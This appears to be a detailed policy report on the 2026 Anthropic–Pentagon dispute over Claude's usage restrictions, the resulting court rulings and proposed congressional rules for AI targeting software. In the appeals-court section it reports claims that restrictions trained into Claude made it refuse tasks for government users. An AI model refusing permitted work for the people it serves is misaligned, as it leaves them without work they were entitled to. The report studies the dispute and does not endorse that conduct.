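A supplier's contract can limit how the military uses software, as well as affect who pays for a mistake. A company may refuse to sell its product for a use that the law allows. If the Pentagon accepts such a term and then ignores it, it breaks the contract but not necessarily the law of armed conflict. Victims of a strike normally can't sue over the breach because they aren't parties to the contract.

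### What Anthropic's restrictions covered

Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Otherwise the policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

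The full policy does not seem to be public. The clearest guide to the weapons restriction is *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, which Anthropic's chief executive published on 26 February 2026. He described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Under that definition, Claude could flag a building, rank it above other targets and suggest a missile, as long as a person then approved the attack. Amodei added that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two restrictions had not held back the military's use of its models.

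The word "entirely" makes it hard to argue that "lethal autonomous warfare" covers an officer who approves 200 targets with one click, because that officer is still in the loop. The restriction did not set a minimum review time or require a second source. The surveillance restriction protected only Americans, so it would not have stopped an analyst from using Claude to search the phone records of an Iranian city for possible targets. Neither restriction would have corrected the old label on the school in Minab.

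Anthropic's weapons restriction went further than Pentagon policy in one respect. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them, but Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in such weapons even with that approval.

Anthropic could do little to enforce this. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because the company can't see the Pentagon's prompts and can't alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. If a unit had connected Claude to a drone that attacked on its own, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a business partner or a newspaper. It could then have complained of a breach or refused to supply the next model. Anthropic can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, which became important in court.

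### From a $200 million agreement to a removal order

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two restrictions already applied to Pentagon work, and officials had not called them a security risk. The Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" into all of the department's contracts for AI services. The instruction appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

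Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy said, and the government did not dispute, that Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The district court later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

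Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The bombing of Iran began the following day, with Claude still running in Maven.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued the 180-day removal order. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates the order to 6 March, while the district court dates it to 5 March.

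### Whether the Pentagon still uses Claude

The 180 days ran out at the start of September. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that it finished the removal, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude still runs in Maven.

The lawsuits make this harder to work out. On 26 March the district court suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one of the two designations, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. In April National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said the administration was reportedly letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude. News reports that month also said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model. In August the district court noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. Since then an appeals court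 has upheld the other designation, so the Pentagon may lawfully exclude Claude for now. These rulings and reports don't show which model a targeting officer uses today.

### What "any lawful use" adds

A clause that allows any lawful use adds no new limit, because the Pentagon already had to obey the law. But if the Pentagon used a model for something plainly illegal, the clause might let the supplier end the contract without waiting for a prosecutor to act. The supplier would first have to find out about the use and show that it was illegal. For a mistaken strike, it would have to prove that a commander's reliance on the software was unreasonable, probably without seeing the target file.

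OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The excerpt OpenAI published at the time allowed all lawful purposes, but barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This looks similar to Anthropic's restriction, which applied whatever Pentagon policy required, but it probably forbids much less. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is vague enough for the Pentagon to argue that it doesn't require human control of a particular weapon.

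In an internal message that leaked in early March, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He later apologised for the message in a statement that Anthropic published.

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The full Pentagon contracts of OpenAI, Google and xAI do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot compare them clause by clause. Hegseth's January instruction covered all AI contracts, so an "any lawful use" clause is probably now standard.

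A contract's exact wording matters most when the rules change. Suppose Pentagon policy required an officer to approve every strike on a building, and a new defence secretary cancelled that policy. A contract that itself banned strikes on buildings without an officer's approval would still ban them. If the contract banned them only "where Pentagon policy requires approval", the ban would lapse the same day. If it referred to the policy "as of 1 March 2026", the old standard would last until both sides agreed to amend the contract. OpenAI said that its agreement worked this last way, by referring to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. Whether a court would agree depends on the full text.

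Trump has ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Anthropic's restriction and OpenAI's clause are both about weapons that act without a person, so changing the directive would not alter what either contract allows a model to do when it only recommends targets.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth's determination relied on two laws that define "supply chain risk" differently. Both require him to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

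| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
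| Which court heard the case | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252, that the government had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech. In an earlier ruling in March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never applied this label to an American company.

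By August the government had retreated from its main technical claim, that Anthropic might have a hidden way into deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining reason was that it could not "trust" Anthropic. Lin noted that the two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until after the dispute became public. The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly, but Lin found that the government had not proved this.

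Hegseth's announcement had also gone far beyond what section 3252 allows. The Justice Department told the court that the designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms. She wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Under her ruling, it could have declined to buy Claude because of the two restrictions.

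### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military AI purchases during a war, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

The D.C. Circuit's final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would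 work when needed.

That operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in the raid, while Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. According to the San Francisco ruling, Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas read it as skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. By training Claude to refuse some tasks, Anthropic could therefore "manipulate" the product to "deny" its use. He accepted that Anthropic meant well, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

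Anthropic answered that it has no remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. He also thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining how each contractor used Claude. He considered any failure to give advance notice harmless because Anthropic later presented its case to the department and lost.

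On free speech, Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin had found the opposite about the parallel designation. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with her reading of section 3252, because that law has a narrower definition.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

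There are reasonable arguments for each reading. "Maliciously" describes only one item in the statute's list, which suggests that Congress did not mean to require a bad motive for the others. But CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that if "manipulate" covers any control over what a product does, it covers the ordinary terms of a software licence. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that Congress's statements when it passed the law point to different threats from the one the majority described.

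The majority's worry about training also applies to companies that accept every Pentagon term. OpenAI or xAI could train a future model to refuse certain military tasks even if its contract allows them. In the San Francisco case, the government said that Anthropic might secretly change Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, an "any lawful use" clause would not remove the risk, and the Pentagon would need to test each new version, which it already does before deployment, according to Lin's ruling.

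On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided by early December. Until it does, the designation stands. Lawyers at Blank Rome have told contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

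### What the courts did not decide

Both cases were about buying software. Neither court ruled on whether any AI-assisted strike in Iran was lawful, whether Claude's work in Maven breached Anthropic's terms, or whether Claude is reliable enough to help pick targets.

The D.C. Circuit mentioned that someone could use Claude to identify a target, decide that it meets the criteria for attack and launch a weapon. The court did not find that the law permits this, or say what "any lawful use" would allow in a particular attack. Even if Anthropic wins before the full court, the Pentagon could refuse to buy any model with restrictions.

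### Who should set the limits

The first argument against private limits is that they are undemocratic, because neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's executives, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses.

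Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. A commander facing a swarm of drones wouldn't have time for that call. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

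Anthropic agreed that the military, not a company, makes operational decisions. It said its restrictions covered broad types of use and were based on its knowledge of how its models fail. Amodei wrote that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on improving them. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that believes its product will kill the wrong people in some use has a good reason not to sell it for that use, even to an elected government.

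The two sides were closer on autonomous weapons than their public statements suggested. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said in February that the department did not want AI weapons that operate "without human involvement", according to WFMD. If he meant it, Anthropic's restriction would have barely limited the military at the time. They disagreed about who could change the policy later. Under the Pentagon's terms, officials could change it without asking the company, and often without asking Congress.

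The government's argument is much stronger against a supplier that wants to be consulted during a battle than against one that states its limits before signing. In the second case, the Pentagon knows what it is buying and can choose another product, so it can keep control of its operations without excluding the company from its whole supply chain.

Even a restriction the Pentagon accepts protects civilians only while the military depends on the supplier that set it. Anthropic could have dropped its last two restrictions under commercial pressure, since it expected the government's measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Pentagon could also switch to a model with looser terms.

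## Rules before Congress and in international talks

The Pentagon can rewrite its directives and change its suppliers, but it can't repeal a statute, so a limit set by Congress could outlast any one defence secretary. By 7 December 2026 Congress had not set such a limit for AI that recommends targets. The House and Senate versions of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy, would both regulate some of this software, but they were still proposals.

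### What existing statutes require

So far Congress has mostly dealt with military AI by declaring a policy on nuclear weapons and asking the Pentagon for reports. Five provisions of recent defence acts are the most relevant to the use of AI to pick targets.

| Provision | What it does | Whether it reaches Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251 of the act for 2024 | Makes the Pentagon tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes Directive 3000.09 | Only if a change brings targeting software under the directive |
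| Section 1638 of the act for 2025 | Declares that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision | Only if Maven had a part in nuclear operations |
| Section 1066 of the act for 2025 | Requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | No, as long as a person approves each target |
| Section 1061 of the act for 2026 | Makes the Pentagon tell the defence committees about waivers under Directive 3000.09 | Probably not, because the directive largely leaves Maven out |
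| Section 1533 of the act for 2026 | Orders the Pentagon to set up a team that assesses AI models across the department | Probably |

None of the five provisions in the table sets conditions for using AI to nominate targets. If Maven proposed a building as a target based on one old database entry, and a commander approved it within a minute, the commander might breach the duty to take feasible precautions under the law of armed conflict, but would not breach any of these provisions.

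The rule on nuclear weapons states a policy but does not prohibit anything. In 2023, as the Arms Control Association notes, members of both parties sought an outright ban on AI launch decisions. The Senate's bill for 2027 now contains such a ban.

Section 251 matters more than usual this year because Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. If Hegseth has issued a new version without publishing it, the defence committees should still know about it. But they would learn of the change only after he had made it, and he would not need their consent.

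Section 1533 is the provision most relevant to Claude because it covers AI models in general, whether or not they are part of a weapon. It requires the Pentagon to develop a way to assess models but doesn't specify how well a model must perform before a targeting staff may use it. It also became law only about ten weeks before the war.

Congress can also put pressure on the Pentagon through hearings and money. Hearings are a weak tool, since Hegseth could answer Rosen's question about human control by promising to follow the law. Withholding money can work better. The act for 2026 held back a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the defence committees unedited video of its strikes on boats near Latin America. Congress could use the same method to get the Minab investigation. Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were already poor by the summer, and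 *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between them.

### The House bill and targeting software

Section 1524 of the House bill, proposed by Representative Sara Jacobs, would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to cover AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. The wording quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering and recommendations to attack. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

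This would clearly cover Maven, whether or not it counts as a weapon system. It would also cover Claude when staff use it inside Maven to find, summarise or rank possible targets. The word "intended" leaves some room for argument. If the Pentagon installed a model to summarise supply reports and an analyst pasted a target file into it, the Pentagon could say it never intended the model to influence a strike.

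According to Just Security, the updated policy would have to cover human responsibility and intervention, audits, risk, testing and training. It would also have to sort AI systems into categories and specify the uses and constraints for each. That last requirement might have helped the staff who reviewed the Minab target and reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Under a well-written policy, they could have checked whether anyone had approved Maven for that task.

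Section 1524 mostly lists topics and leaves the Pentagon to write the rules. The department could satisfy it with another phrase as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The defence committees would then have to decide whether to accept that wording or write something more exact the following year.

House section 1502, also from Jacobs, would create a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. It would probably cover both Maven and Claude. Under such a programme, an officer could have reported after the Minab strike that colleagues had relied on Maven for a warning it didn't give. While the bombing continued, other commands could then have checked whether their own staff made the same assumption.

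Whether such a report would count as an "incident" depends on how the Pentagon defines the term. If the programme accepted only reports of software malfunctions, a report that Maven did not flag the school might not qualify.

A third House provision, section 1089, would require doctrine for unmanned autonomous systems. The Pentagon would have to ensure "compliance with safety and legal requirements", but the provision prescribes no specific safeguards and would not cover Maven.

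### The Senate's "ultimate human responsibility"

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version on 10 June. It drew heavily on a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, whose text the Republican majority accepted into its draft. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft also largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

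Section 1647, the main provision, covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, according to Just Security. It would therefore probably apply to Maven and the models inside it. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The section defines this as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", ensure that the use is legal, and understand the weapon system's operational context.

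This definition is clearer than anything in Directive 3000.09, but it fits a drone much better than it fits Maven. An operator can stop a drone that is about to attack the wrong vehicle. Maven doesn't use force, and a commander can already reject any target it proposes. The Pentagon could therefore argue that Maven met the first part of the definition on the day the war began. For a system that recommends targets, the more important question is whether the commander knows enough to reject the wrong ones.

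Other parts of section 1647 would probably do more. Covered systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. An investigator of the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi could have used such a record to check whether Maven proposed the parked car as a target, and from what data.

Recording "logic" is harder with a language model than with a simple database search. The Pentagon can ask the model why it ranked one building above another, but the explanation may not match what produced the ranking. A log of the request and the documents the model retrieved would usually be better evidence than the model's explanation.

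The section would also divide systems into two tiers based on how much human judgment is needed to reduce the risk to American personnel and civilians. Its effect would depend largely on whether the Pentagon classifies a whole system or each use of it. Maven summarises routine reports as well as nominating targets, so a single tier would restrict the summaries too much or the targeting too little. If the Pentagon classified each use separately, it could require more checks when staff ask Claude for a ranked list of buildings without adding any to the summaries.

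Operators would need training in how to question or override an AI system's outputs and how to disengage the system. This should reduce automation bias, but at Minab the absence of a warning may have misled staff more than anything Maven displayed. The training would therefore also have to cover what the system doesn't check for.

Much of the rest of section 1647 repeats Directive 3000.09, including design and legal reviews before fielding and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. But section 1647 would put these duties in a statute and extend them beyond weapons to military AI used in targeting.

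A separate repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses would be especially useful because near misses are probably much more common than wrongful strikes. Suppose that in one month reviewers at one command find 30 civilian buildings labelled as military and remove all of them in time. No casualty investigation would begin, because nobody was hurt, but the 30 entries in the repository would show that the database needs work before a reviewer misses an error.

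Section 1653 is much less detailed. It would require the defence secretary to issue regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command and ensure that no weapon system removes human responsibility. It would apply to Claude only loosely, since it covers weapons and the people who use them. It would probably have changed nothing at the approval step in Minab, because an American commander approved that strike. The regulations might make it easier to identify that commander afterwards.

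The Senate bill also prohibits three uses of AI outright:

- deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon
- certain kinds of domestic surveillance
- lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment

None of these describes what Claude reportedly did in Iran. The bill doesn't prohibit AI from selecting targets for nuclear weapons either, although a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

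### What the separate Senate bills add

Several Democratic senators introduced their own bills in May and June, and some contain ideas that would help with target nomination. Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence. For Maven, testers could add 50 schools and clinics that used to be military buildings to a practice database and count how many Maven flags. The Senate committee requires a test against an adaptive enemy, but that test might not include any schools. Schiff's bill would also require a named commander to be accountable for each attack or class of attacks.

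Gillibrand's bill would require a person to further review uncertain or anomalous outputs. At Minab, the conflict between a military label and a picture of a painted sports field could have triggered such a review if someone had connected the two.

Elissa Slotkin's bill consists mainly of the same three prohibitions as the Senate committee's text, but it would let the defence secretary waive the one on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances. One condition is that the system's error rate must not exceed that of trained human operators. The committee dropped the waiver, including this comparison with humans. That is unfortunate for targeting software, because there is no evidence comparing staff with and without Maven.

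Mark Kelly proposed keeping records of targeting decisions and writing into law an office for reducing civilian harm. He and Republican Tom Cotton also introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon study whether military personnel lose skills as they rely more on AI. If analysts stop interpreting satellite images themselves, they may eventually be unable to spot the errors they are supposed to catch.

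### Pace, review time and civilian harm

According to Just Security, none of the bills deals with the pace and scale of AI-assisted campaigns. They rely on human judgment to catch mistakes but don't specify how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. An officer who approved hundreds of targets in a day could have the authority to intervene in every strike but not know when to do so.

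A minimum review time per target would be a poor solution. An officer could leave each file open for ten minutes and do something else, and no single minimum would suit every target.

Congress could instead require particular checks. For example, it could forbid a planned strike on a fixed building unless an analyst had compared the target's label with an image less than 90 days old. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction already used that limit for images in collateral damage estimates. Congress would need to make an exception for troops under fire and perhaps for other emergencies. At Minab, such a rule would have required someone either to look at a current picture of the school or to leave it off the first day's list. The rule would also indirectly limit the pace of a campaign, because a command could attack only as many fixed sites as its staff had checked.

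None of the separate Senate bills systematically requires the Pentagon to assess the harm an AI system could do to civilians before deploying it. They also don't require reviews after a strike of whether AI contributed to civilian deaths. Kelly's proposed office would protect part of the civilian-harm system that Hegseth has cut, but his bill doesn't connect that office to its rules on AI.

The bills are also strongest at the end of the targeting process, when a person decides whether to attack. They deal less with the earlier work of building target files and lists. If Claude left a caveat out of a summary two weeks before a strike, an operator with full control over the missile would still not know about the caveat.

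### Whether the rules would slow useful tools

William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, thinks AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight". But he warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls could constrain AI unnecessarily and make the military miss opportunities. He expects the hard part will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

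This is a serious objection, because delay can cause errors too. Suppose the current model omits an important caveat from 20 of every 1,000 summaries, and a newer model omits one from only 10 of every 1,000. For a command that summarises 5,000 files a month, a three-month review of the new model would mean 150 more missed caveats, while a three-day review would mean about five.

The delay from a review depends mainly on how long reviewers take. Running 1,000 test files through a language model takes hours, even if testers report the results separately for each language. Waiting for staff and signatures probably takes longer. Congress could require a quick test for each new version and keep full reviews for new uses.

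The Senate bill would give much of the testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's money by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. With less money, the office might become the bottleneck that critics fear, or it might approve systems after barely examining them. Even quick tests need people to run them, so Congress would need to fund the office as well as require the tests.

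Another objection is that the House wording is too broad, since even a weather forecast could "support" a decision about force. The Pentagon could use its categories to put few conditions on a weather model and more on a program that proposes buildings to bomb. Clark's account suggests why programs that propose targets need attention. He told the magazine that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, but that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its answer.

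### Where the 2027 bill stood in December

The House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The full Senate doesn't seem to have passed its own, since in mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft.

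On the morning of 7 December, the negotiated text of the defence bill was not yet public. Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026), quoting Politico, reported that senators might release it that day and wanted to merge it with a stopgap funding bill and other legislation. House Republican leaders preferred to pass the funding bill first and perhaps take up the defence bill a week later. Trump had no final bill to sign, so sections 1502, 1524, 1647 and 1653 had no legal force.

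Congress normally finishes the annual defense bill late in the year. Leaders of the two armed services committees released their agreement on the 2026 act on 8 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. They negotiated it without a formal conference committee, as Congress had done for the 2022, 2023 and 2025 acts, and attached it to an unrelated bill. Negotiators can drop a provision in this process without a public vote on it.

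The House bill would have the Pentagon write most of the AI rules, but it clearly names targeting software. The Senate bill would put more duties into the statute, but it defines human responsibility in terms that suit weapons. For target nomination, the best result would combine the House's scope with the Senate's requirements for records, testing and training. If negotiators dropped section 1524 and limited section 1647 to autonomous weapons, the final act could contain a long chapter on military AI and still not cover Maven.

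Even the strongest version would mainly depend on Congress for enforcement. Neither bill is known to let victims of a strike sue. Members could demand the required reports, question officials about them and withhold money if the Pentagon didn't comply.

### The 2023 political declaration and the UN resolutions

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States wrote and launched in February 2023, is the international document that best fits Maven. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general and lists "generating recommendations" among the things AI may do, so it includes decision-support systems.

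Countries that endorse the declaration say they will have senior officials oversee uses of AI with serious consequences, test systems for well-defined uses throughout their service life, and train staff to reduce the risk of automation bias. These commitments would have been relevant to staff who expected too much of Maven. But the declaration is not legally binding, and nobody checks whether countries keep to it. The United States could ignore it without breaking international law, unless the same conduct broke a binding rule such as the duty to take precautions.

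American support for such documents has weakened. In February 2026, about three weeks before the war, the United States declined to sign another non-binding declaration at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain.

In Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, the UN General Assembly also affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life. It asked the secretary-general to collect countries' views on military uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, which are the subject of an earlier resolution, 78/241. Those other uses include decision support, and the ICRC made its 16 recommendations on decision-support systems in its reply. General Assembly resolutions on weapons are recommendations, so Resolution 79/239 doesn't bind the United States or give an inspector access to Maven.

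### The treaty talks in Geneva

The talks most likely to produce a binding treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The United States is one of its 128 members. The members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

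The convention's members met in Geneva in November for a review conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit machines that kill without human control. Because the convention works by consensus, any member could block the negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States.

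The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement left open whether the accord would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

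Faster progress in the talks would have done little to limit Claude's reported role in Iran, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would normally exclude decision-support software. Governments could extend the talks to target recommendations, but they would then have to agree on how much human review is enough, as well as resolve the questions that already divide them.

The United States could block a treaty in Geneva under the consensus rule. Any treaty adopted there as a protocol to the convention would bind only the countries that separately accept it. For the United States, the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it.
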